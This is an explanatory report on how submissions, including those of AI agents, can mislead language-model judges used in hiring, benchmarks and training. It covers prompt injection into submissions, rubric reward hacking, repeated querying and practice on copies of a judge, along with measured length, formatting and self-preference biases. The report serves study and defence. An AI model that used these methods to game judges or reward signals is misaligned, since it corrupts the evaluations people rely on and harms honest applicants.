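# AI agents that exploit weaknesses in other systems' automated judges

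## What an automated judge is and how a submission can mislead it

An automated judge is a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, that scores, ranks or accepts submissions in place of a person. For example, an employer with several hundred applications for one job has a language model rank the candidates, and a recruiter may read only the top of the list. Many of the applicants have also used a language model to write their résumé or cover letter, so the judge is often ranking text that another model wrote.

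An applicant's choice of writing tool can change an automated judge's verdict even when the applicant's qualifications stay the same. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) took 500 candidates, fifty for each of ten job postings, had eleven models write a cover letter for every candidate, and had nine models score the results. In the worst pairing, about 8% of well-qualified candidates lost their place because of a mismatch of writing models. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found a related effect with résumés in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*: most of the models they tested preferred their own version to the human original, even when quality was controlled for. Nobody in either experiment was trying to cheat, and a contestant, meaning the person or AI agent who enters a submission and gains from a high score, has more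 options when trying to do so.

The number of employers that let a model do the ranking is uncertain. SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI for recruiting. That figure includes tasks such as scheduling interviews, so the share with an automated judge is probably smaller. The products are on sale, though. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) lists Greenhouse and Lever as commercial hiring platforms with built-in AI résumé analysis. Josh Millet, chief executive of the testing company Criteria, told Fortune (2026) that AI tools are largely behind a surge in applications, which gives employers another reason to automate reading them.

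### The parts of a judge and its three formats

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process in one line (LLM stands for large language model):

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the submission, C is the context supplied by whoever runs the judge, P is the language model and E is the verdict. The context holds the instructions and often a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually with weights. The symbol ⊕ means that software joins the submission and context into one sequence of text. The model reads the whole sequence, and the text it produces next is the verdict. Much of the trouble starts with this joining, because the model has to infer which words to follow and which to assess, even when headings or delimiters mark where the submission begins and ends.

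A rubric is a list of criteria used to calculate a score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme in which the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for a nursing post gives 3 points for a current licence, 2 for ward experience and 1 for clear writing. A résumé that meets the first and last criteria scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67.

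*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) sorts judges by how many submissions they take at once. A judge given one submission returns an absolute mark (often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10) or a plain accept or reject. A judge given two picks the better or declares a tie, and a judge given more ranks them. Recruitment systems also use ranking. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of that field, describes language models that compare several candidates and re-order a list. Research that Gu and colleagues cite finds that verdicts on pairs match human judgement more closely than scores do. However, comparing every pair takes many more judgements, because 100 applicants make 4,950 pairs.

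The format also determines what a contestant has to aim for. Raising a score from 8.9 to 9.3 makes no difference if the pass mark is 7, but it may earn the contestant an interview if the employer interviews the top five.

### Where the practice came from

The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. Human ratings were slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which is a poor measure of the quality of advice or an essay. The researchers gave six chatbots 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with those of 58 human raters, mostly graduate students. On the first question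 of each pair, GPT-4 agreed with the humans slightly more often than they agreed with one another (85% versus 81% excluding ties, and 66% versus 63% including them).

The paper also listed weaknesses, saying that a model judge favors whichever answer comes first, longer answers, and possibly answers it wrote itself. Controlled tests have since measured these biases. The biases did little to slow adoption, because a model can judge far more answers than any panel of experts could, costs far less, and gives written reasons for its verdicts.

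Automated judges now rank models on benchmarks, supply the reward signal for training new models, filter unsafe text and assess comments on code changes. Xu and colleagues write that language models are also used by both writers and assessors in social media moderation, education and academic peer review. In peer review, conferences and journals were only beginning to experiment with them at the time. Alibaba Cloud offers a judge that outside developers can call from their own software.

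### Three ways a bad submission can win

A submission can appeal to a judge's bias, meaning a preference unrelated to quality. Verbosity bias is a tendency to score longer answers higher when the extra length does not improve them. Self-preference is a tendency to favour text from the judge's own model more than its quality warrants. A framing effect occurs when describing the same submission differently changes the verdict. In hiring, Pagan and colleagues traced much of the advantage of some writing models to stylistic cues, including a letter's readability and how closely its wording matches the advertisement. A contestant can benefit from a bias without knowing it exists, by using the tool the judge favours.

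In prompt injection, by contrast, the contestant places text in the submission that the judge treats as an instruction rather than as material to assess. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* that ordinary security measures don't help, because a digital signature proves that a file arrived intact from its rightful sender, which is also true of a submission containing injected text.

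The last way to mislead a judge is to satisfy the stated criteria without the substance behind them. Mahmoud and colleagues classified about 53,000 cases in which a judge had credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. Sometimes the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In the nursing example, this would mean giving credit to a résumé that mentioned only a licence when the rubric asked for both a licence and a supervised placement. In other cases, the judge credited a claim the text never made, or accepted the right general topic when the criterion asked for a precise statement. A better judge makes fewer such errors, but if the rubric leaves out something important, such as factual accuracy, even a judge that applies it perfectly will reward the wrong work. To tell the two problems apart, the team first gave the same rubric to stronger judges, which exposes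 errors of reading, and then asked strong judges for an overall opinion without a rubric, which exposes gaps in the criteria.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the field differently, into instruction attacks, which give the judge a command, and content attacks, which work without one. The two call for different defenses. A filter can search for commands, while catching a content attack means checking whether several different models reach the same verdict. Neither check would do much about a gap in the rubric, since all the models would be using the same incomplete criteria.

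An applicant who describes real experience in the terms of the job advertisement is tailoring the application honestly, as the employer hopes. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score a model is trained or rated on goes up but the work gets no better. In hiring, honest tailoring is hard to distinguish from reward hacking because nobody can easily check the work.

### What a contestant controls and what it knows

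In the usual set-up, described by Li and colleagues, the contestant controls only its own submission and cannot see its rivals' submissions. The platform controls the instructions, the rubric and the choice of model. Other people can also corrupt a judge, for example by editing its rubric or poisoning its training data, but they need access that a contestant does not have. Al Masoud and colleagues report an experiment by Maloyan and Namiot in which tampering with the judge's own instructions worked better than tampering through the submission, by 15 percentage points on average. A published success rate that pools the two kinds of attack therefore overstates what a contestant can do.

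Contestants differ much more in what they know about the judge than in what they control. A contestant who knows nothing about the judge can still try a standard manipulation. Eight of the fifteen methods that Li and colleagues tested are of this kind, fixed in advance and not adapted to the judge's response. Many contestants know the criteria from a job advertisement, a published marking scheme or a conference's guidelines for reviewers.

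Past verdicts are more useful, provided there are enough of them. A contestant that can submit repeatedly keeps the changes that raise its score and drops the others. Three of the methods in the same study need only this kind of feedback. A model in training gets a verdict on every attempt, whereas a job applicant typically gets one rejection without reasons and learns very little from it.

A contestant with a copy of the judge can privately test as many submissions as it likes, and if it can inspect the copy's internal workings, it can calculate which changes to the text will raise the score. The copy need not be exact. Al Masoud and colleagues describe work by Raina and colleagues in which manipulations found with a small open model also inflated the scores that much larger models gave. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) hypothesizes that many smaller companies and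 government agencies screen applicants with off-the-shelf models, which an applicant could also rent for testing. These tests would only be approximate, because the applicant would lack the employer's instructions, and Li and colleagues found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on how its instructions are worded.

### How researchers measure success

All of the measures start from ground truth, an independent check of whether a submission is good. For code this can be a test, and for mathematics a known answer. Hiring has almost no ground truth, because nobody observes how the rejected candidates would have done. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* avoids this problem by constructing pairs of résumés in which the better candidate is known from the start. Pagan and colleagues had to use the judges' scores for the CV alone as their baseline of merit. Mahmoud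 and colleagues used a panel of three leading models, which they called a stronger reference, "not ground truth".

A judge might receive 1,000 submissions, of which 800 are good and 200 bad by ground truth. It accepts 740 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of bad submissions that it accepts, is 20 out of 200, or 10%. It agrees with ground truth on 920 submissions, or 92%. The contestants then manipulate the 200 bad submissions, and the judge accepts 90 of them. The attack success rate, the share of manipulated submissions that get the verdict the contestant wanted, is 45%. If the original 20 are among those 90, the manipulation changed only 70 verdicts out of a possible 180, or 39%. Overall agreement with ground truth falls to 85%, which still looks respectable even though the judge now accepts nearly half of the bad submissions.

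Published figures do not all use these denominators. On medical answers, Mahmoud and colleagues report false positives of 4.4% for GPT-5 and 37.1% for a weaker open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They divide by all verdicts, including those on criteria the answer met, so both figures would be higher as shares of the unmet criteria alone. Studies also define a successful attack differently. When Li and colleagues test a judge that scores single answers, they count any rise in a poor answer's score as a success, whether or not it would change a decision. When the judge compares two answers, they count a success only if it picks the poor answer over the good one. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) uses a stricter standard, which treats a judge as robust if it keeps its original verdict after someone manipulates one of the submissions.

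It also matters whether a test is static or adaptive. In a static test, the manipulations are fixed in advance. In an adaptive test, the contestant changes its submission in response to the judge's verdicts or defences. A low success rate in a static test shows only that the judge withstands those particular manipulations. When Li and colleagues tested Alibaba's service, standard manipulations had little effect, but ones they had optimised succeeded.

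### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

People who validate a judge usually check how often it agrees with human raters on a sample of ordinary submissions. This is a sensible test of ordinary use, but nobody wrote those submissions to exploit the judge's mistakes. A contestant looks for mistakes that are too rare in ordinary submissions to noticeably change the agreement rate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds that language models' verdicts tend to read as coherent and plausible even when they are wrong, so a casual inspection will not reveal the mistakes either.

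*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites work in which "null models", programs that return the same output whatever the question, won surprisingly often on some automatically judged benchmarks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful can score well in validation on ordinary data but do worse on answers produced under attack.

In the founding paper, Zheng and colleagues compared three automated judges with votes from a public site where users compare chatbots. Again leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time, GPT-3.5 83% and an early Claude model 84%. They also took 23 answers and padded each with a reworded repetition of its own content. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, GPT-4 in 9%. The sample is small, and GPT-4's lead in agreement widens to about ten points when ties count,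 but agreement alone would still have given little warning of a tenfold difference in how often padding misled the judges.

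## What theory predicts when contestants know how they are scored

Economists and computer scientists modelled contestants who adapt their behaviour to a scoring rule long before anyone used a language model as a judge. Their examples are banks, schools, search engines and government contracts, and in most of their models everyone can read the rule. That is a strong assumption when the judge is a language model, but it lets researchers work out exactly who games the rule and who is harmed as a result.

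### A published rule and the price of gaming it

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a school could use it to predict which applicants will do well. Parents who learn this can fill an attic with unread books. In the paper's model, the judge publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting submissions. Each contestant reads the rule and may then change its submission. Changes take money or effort, and both sides know how much. The judge tries to give each contestant the verdict it deserved before the change.

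A contestant with original submission x picks the version y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c is the cost of getting from x to y. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so the contestant changes the submission only if an accepted version costs less than 2 to reach.

The judge sets its rule before contestants respond, so it can allow for gaming. Suppose that applicants who would honestly score above 50 are qualified, and that polishing an application enough to gain one point takes effort equal to a tenth of an interview's value. With a pass mark of 50, everyone whose honest score is above 40 will pass, because the interview is worth more to them than the effort of reaching the mark. Raising the pass mark to 60 means that only those above 50 will pass, which makes the verdicts right again. Hardt and colleagues prove that a judge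 can efficiently learn a near-optimal rule when costs are "separable", which roughly means that the cost of a change is the price of the new state minus the value of the old one, as when someone trades in old books for new ones. For cost functions in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They also tested the approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost function was only roughly right.

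With the higher pass mark, an applicant who honestly scores 55 must now add five points of polish or lose the interview. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average effort or money that qualified people must spend to be accepted. It proves that any rule more accurate under gaming than the ordinary pass mark also imposes a higher burden. The proof assumes that looking more qualified always takes more effort or money and that looking less qualified takes none.

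The burden can also differ between groups. If the same change takes one group twice as much effort as another, its burden is twice as large, and every rise in the pass mark widens the gap. Burdens can differ even when the effort is equal, because qualified members of one group may start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in a job application, which may indicate carelessness in a native speaker but not in someone writing in a second language. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, they found that among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising the pass mark increased the relative burden on the Black borrowers at every level of effort they tried.

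### When a rule can reward real work

Contestants in these models can look better but cannot become better. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) instead gives the contestant a fixed budget of effort to divide between improving and gaming. In its example, a student is scored on a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 to both scores, while an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 to the test score alone and an hour of copying homework answers adds 3 to the homework score alone.

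If only the test counts, an hour of cheating earns 3 points and an hour of study earns 2, so the student cheats. If the test and the other mark count equally, and marks rise in proportion to effort, an hour of study earns 4 points and an hour of either kind of gaming earns 3, so the student studies. Gaming raises each mark more than study does, but study raises both at once, so a suitable weighting can make it the best choice.

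No grading scheme in which better marks earn a better grade can make the student study if cheating and copying produce the same marks in less time. In this example they take longer, because replacing an hour of study requires 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying. If cheating and copying each added 5 per hour, the replacement would take only 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 of an hour, and the student would not study under any such scheme. Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that if any such scheme can produce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can, so using a weighted rubric does not in itself limit the effort a grader can encourage.

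The result is rather discouraging for an automated judge. Writing tools can polish text with almost no effort, so when text alone can satisfy every criterion, the replacement time is close to zero and adjusting the weights won't help. The judge needs a criterion that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work sample.

### Why a score loses information as the stakes rise

Gaming can make a score less useful even when it changes nobody's real quality. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models contestants who differ both in what they would submit if nobody were scoring them and in how easily they can inflate it. As the stakes rise, the score becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the quality the judge cares about. If everyone inflated by the same amount, the judge could subtract it, but because gaming ability varies, a high score may come from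 either a good contestant or a good gamer.

The same economists' follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), puts the observed score as

x = η + mβγ

where η is natural quality, γ is gaming ability, m is how easy the score is to manipulate, and β is how strongly the decision depends on the score. To see what this implies, take m as 1 and let quality and gaming ability be unrelated, each with a variance of 1. The average squared error of the decision is then (1 − β)² + β⁴. An employer who ignores the score (β = 0) has an error of 1. An employer who takes it at face value (β = 1) also has an error of 1, because the inflation has cancelled out everything the score was worth.

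An employer who keeps re-estimating the right weight from new data settles at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. Committing in advance to a weight of 0.59 reduces the error to 0.29, because contestants have less reason to inflate. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best committed weight is generally lower than the one reached by re-estimating, assuming that decisions and inflation are both linear. The commitment is hard to keep because, once contestants have responded to 0.59, the weight that best fits the new data is about 0.74. In a competitive market, a firm that holds back from using the data is also at a disadvantage to its rivals.

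They also found that showing the same behaviour to more observers can make that behaviour less informative to the existing ones. If many employers rent the same model as a judge, a trick that works on one may work on all, so contestants have more reason to look for it.

### Contestants who compete on quality and price

Firms bidding for a contract have to outscore one another rather than reach a pass mark. *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) analyses scoring auctions, in which each firm bids a quality and a price, and a published formula combines the two into one score. Che found that a buyer who can commit to a formula should give quality less weight than it has in the buyer's own preferences, which limits the profits of the most efficient firms. If the buyer can't commit, the only feasible formula is one that matches those preferences.

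The simplest scoring formula is quality points minus price. Suppose bidder A offers quality 80 at a price of 50 and bidder B offers 70 at 45. A wins 30 to 25. Now suppose either bidder can add 8 points to its quality score through wording alone.

| Who inflates | A's score | B's score | Winner | Value to buyer | Who would gain by changing course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 25 | A | 30 | B, by inflating |
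| B only | 30 | 33 | B | 25 | A, by inflating |
| Both | 38 | 33 | A | 30 | B, by stopping |
| A only | 38 | 25 | A | 30 | A, by stopping |

When only B inflates, the buyer gets a bid worth 25 instead of 30. When both inflate, A wins, just as when neither does, and the only loss is the cost of inflating. As long as winning is worth more than inflating costs, A or B has a reason to switch in every row, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

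In equilibrium, each bidder chooses at random whether to inflate. Suppose winning is worth 10, inflating costs 2, and A has the better bid. If B inflates 20% of the time, A earns 8 on average whether it inflates or not. If A inflates 80% of the time, B breaks even on average when it inflates. The worse bid wins only when B inflates and A doesn't, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If inflating costs 5, this rises to 25%. So in this example, the worse bid wins less often when inflating costs less, because the better bidder inflates more often.

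In *The Economics of Doping*, Berentsen (2002) found the same pattern among athletes. When a drug helps the weaker athlete more, the favourite may take it more often than the underdog and still win less often than in a clean contest. On average, neither athlete ever does better than if the drug did not exist.

*Competitive procurement with corruption* (Burguet and Che, 2004) models a procurement official who takes bribes to overstate a firm's quality by up to a fixed amount. When that amount is large, the more efficient firm sometimes loses, and price competition weakens. When it is small, the more efficient firm still wins, and the buyer benefits because that firm has to bid more aggressively. Burguet and Che recommend giving quality less weight relative to price. A later paper, *Procurement Auctions under Quality Manipulation Corruption*, finds that the buyer may do better to overstate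 its preference for quality. The right correction therefore depends on details of the market that a buyer may not know.

The row in which both inflate looks harmless only because both bids gain the same 8 points. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, found that self-promotional text stops helping applicants once most of them use it. But a writing tool may instead raise all bids to the same quality score. If A and B both score 85 for quality, B wins by 40 to 35 because it is cheaper, and the buyer again gets the worse bid.

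Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, estimated what this might do to a real market. On the freelancing site Freelancer.com, workers bid for coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Before language models, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a sample where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took less effort for more able workers, so employers could use it as some indication of ability. After language models spread, employers paid much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

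They then fitted a model to the earlier data and simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to charge more, and their profiles gave employers little other evidence of ability. The total economic loss was only about 1%, partly because nobody had to spend time on proposals. The employers were people, so this is evidence about losing a signal, not about the mistakes of an automated judge.

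### What repeated tries do to a low error rate

All of these models give the contestant a single scored attempt. Suppose instead that a judge wrongly accepts a bad submission 5% of the time, and that a contestant may resubmit until it succeeds. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful acceptance in n tries is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If a judge has a 5% chance of error on each independent try, the chance of at least one error passes one half after 14 tries and is about 64% after 20. Keeping that chance to 5% over 20 tries would require an error rate of about 0.26% per try, nearly twenty times lower.

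Real tries are seldom independent. A judge that has recognised a weak submission may well recognise a reworded copy, so twenty near-identical attempts can be much less likely to succeed than twenty different ones. But a contestant that learns from each verdict can succeed more than 5% of the time on later tries. The calculation still shows why an error rate measured on one submission per person is a poor guide to how a judge will perform when someone can query it repeatedly. Later training experiments test whether such exposure predicts exploitation. Limiting resubmissions helps only if the contestant cannot practise on a copy of the judge.

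### Secret criteria and random audits

Hardt and colleagues doubt that hiding the scoring rule can prevent gaming for long, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. In Germany, volunteers collected people's credit data to reverse-engineer the secret scoring formula of SCHUFA, a credit agency. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

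Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, showed that secrecy can also make the judge less accurate. In the earlier example, the judge set the pass mark at 60, expecting qualified applicants to polish their way up to it. If applicants wrongly believe the mark is 59, those who honestly score between 50 and 59 will stop at 59, and those between 59 and 60 will change nothing, so all qualified applicants with honest scores below 60 will fail. If they instead believe it is 61, only those between 50 and 51 will fail.

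Ghalme and colleagues call the error of a secret rule minus the error of the same rule made public the "price of opacity". It can be large, and in their experiments with loan data, secrecy most harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. It can also be negative, which means that hiding the rule reduces error. The comparison applies to a judge whose passing threshold has already been raised to offset gaming, so it doesn't show that designers should publish the criteria of a judge without that adjustment.

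Randomness works differently, because the judge can announce it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) lets the judge publish a probability of acceptance instead of a yes or no. If that probability rises steadily in the hiring example, from zero at a score of 40 to 100% at 60, an applicant gains 5% of an interview's value from one more point but gives up 10% to get it, so nobody inflates their score. In return, the employer accepts some chance errors, since an unqualified applicant at 45 gets an interview a quarter of the time.

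Random audits deter inflation. In the auction example, suppose the buyer sometimes checks the winner and that a check always exposes inflation. If B only loses the contract when caught, the buyer has to audit at least 80% of winners to make inflation unprofitable for B when A is honest. If B also faces a penalty worth 30, auditing 20% is enough. But penalties can't rise without limit, because tests make mistakes and honest contestants may stay away. Berentsen found that the Olympic rules of the time, which fined winners and losers alike, could not always prevent doping while keeping athletes willing to compete. Fines that depended on the athlete's placing could do both with fewer tests.

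Both conditions are hard for an automated judge to meet. An audit needs some ground truth to check against, which hiring mostly lacks, and a penalty does little to deter an agent that can return under a new account. This report later describes tests of whether audits and other defences work in practice.

### Where language models break the assumptions

The judge in these theoretical models chooses its rule and knows what it is. An employer that uses a language model chooses the instructions and the rubric, but the rule contestants face also includes every mistake the model makes in applying them. Nobody chose those mistakes or has a list of them. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested judges that solve a task before they see a submission. In one run on a task the judge had answered incorrectly, the submissions converged on exactly the judge's score.

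Contestants do not know the rule either, at least at first. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who only partly understand the rule or how their efforts affect their scores. Milli and colleagues describe self-published romance writers who traded tips in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's recommendations, and suggest that a judge should raise its threshold gradually as such knowledge spreads. An AI agent with access to verdicts could learn the same things much faster. It may not even need the verdicts, since *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) found that language models gave people effective advice on raising their scores without seeing the decision rule. On average, the results were close to what the standard theory predicts, though the advice to individuals varied more.

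The assumption that matters most for defence is that weak applicants need more effort to reach the pass mark than strong ones. Raising the pass mark from 50 to 60 works because weak applicants have to improve their scores by more. But planting an instruction that makes the judge award full marks takes the same effort whatever the quality of the submission, and it clears a pass mark of 60 as easily as one of 50. A higher pass mark then rejects honest applicants without stopping those who plant instructions.

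## Controlled tests of judges for length, style and self-preference

Researchers can test a judge for one suspected mistake at a time by showing it pairs of submissions that are equal in quality but differ in a single feature, such as length. An unbiased judge should declare a tie or pick each version about equally often. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) scores a bias as the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with the feature, minus the share in which it picks the version without it. If a judge picks the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter one in 10 and declares 10 ties, its bias towards length is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

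The hardest part of these tests is making sure that the two answers are equal in quality. For formatting, a researcher can lay out the same words in two ways. But a longer answer may contain more information, and tests of self-preference compare answers from different models, so one may be better. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from differences in how studies handled this problem.

### Length

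Zheng and colleagues ran an early test with 23 padded answers. Soumik ran a larger one on five judges from 2024 and 2025, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length with elaboration but no new facts. Three judges preferred the padded versions, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the originals. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge picked the complete version at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude therefore favoured longer answers only when the extra text added content.

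Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, got a more reassuring result from 21 judges released up to March 2026, including all five of Soumik's. Across 2,391 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Judge | Bias towards padded answers (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Bias towards formatted answers (Soumik) |
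|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 | +0.68 |

The two studies can produce different results for the same models because they measured different things. Ordinary answers differ in accuracy, tone and much else, which can hide a preference for padding. Soumik tested the situation of a contestant deciding whether to pad a submission, so the padding scores are the better guide to what the contestant would gain. However, those scores come from only 50 pairs, and a single Google model wrote the padding. The two Gemini judges may partly have favoured that model's style, but that can't explain why Llama's preference was the strongest. Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one set of instructions and one measure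 of length.

Padding can also make a judge less likely to pick a correct answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which score another model's answers during its training, on school mathematics. Four of them picked the correct solution over an incorrect one more often when the correct solution was concise than when it was wordy, by between 7.5 and 25 percentage points. The fifth, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was wordy and 50% of the time when it was concise.

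Some of the apparent bias toward longer answers in ordinary comparisons may be a preference for the extra information they contain. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes 2024 research which argued that longer answers win mainly for this reason.

### Correcting scores for length

Length once had a large effect on scores in AlpacaEval, a popular ranking of chatbots. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the chatbot's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the baseline model against its own ordinary answers. The model scored 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when prompted to be concise.

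To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's past verdicts:

P(win) = logistic(q + φ · tanh(d/s) + g)

Here q is the difference in quality between the chatbot and the baseline, d is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, φ is the strength of the length effect, and g adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The tanh function levels off, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. Setting d to zero gives an estimate of how often the chatbot would have won if both answers had been equally long. For example, if q and g add up to −0.4 and length contributes 0.8, the chatbot wins 60% of the time as judged but would win only 40% at equal length.

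With the correction, the baseline model's score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking also moved closer to one based on human votes. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 chatbots the improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The method needs many verdicts on each contestant, so it can work for a leaderboard but not for an employer with one cover letter per applicant.

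### Order, formatting and claimed authorship

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that swapping the order of two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. Among newer judges, Norman and colleagues found that the first answer's share of wins differed from one half by amounts ranging from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Qwen was also among the most consistent judges when asked the same question repeatedly, so a check that only repeats questions would miss this bias. Contestants seldom control the order in which a judge reads submissions, but order matters in markets where AI buyers favour the first offer, as a later section discusses.

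A contestant does control formatting. Soumik presented the same content as plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown version, and each of the four showed a preference at least about as large as any it showed for length. A score of +0.76 means that the judge picks markdown 88% of the time if there are no ties. Readability does not seem to explain this preference. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. There were only two annotators, but the gap is wide.

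There is less evidence on authority, meaning cues about who wrote a text or how sure the writer sounds. Panickssery and colleagues told judges which model had written each summary, then swapped the labels. On one of their two sets of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name. The labels made no clear difference on the other set or with Llama 2 as the judge. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google's October 2026 guidance still lists a confident tone among the things that mislead judges, along with length, order and formatting. The guidance relies on published research, so it adds no new evidence. A later section covers a related effect, in which the description of a code change alters the verdict on it.

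### Self-preference and self-recognition

A judge might prefer its own text because it recognises it. To test this, Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other models and of human writers. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written.

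The researchers had no human ratings of these summaries, but they could still detect bias. If two models judge the same pairs of summaries by the same fair standard, their average probabilities of picking their own summary should add up to 1. The sum was greater than 1 for every two models, so they could not both have been applying that standard.

GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own text. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference increased roughly linearly with it. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. This is consistent with recognition causing self-preference, but the researchers acknowledge that the correlation does not prove it.

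### Familiarity as an explanation

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation that does not need recognition. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If it gave every token 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it is made of tokens the model considered likely.

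Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from two chatbots, and had eight of the chatbots act as judges. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred its rival's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. Three judges had a negative difference, meaning they undervalued their own answers.

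Wataoka and colleagues could calculate perplexity for six of the judges. Most favoured whichever answer had the lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than human voters. For most, it made little difference whether the judge or another model had written that answer. The researchers concluded that judges favour familiar text in general, and favour their own because it is the most familiar to them. They found the same tendency in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so their explanation is untested on the judge with the strongest bias.

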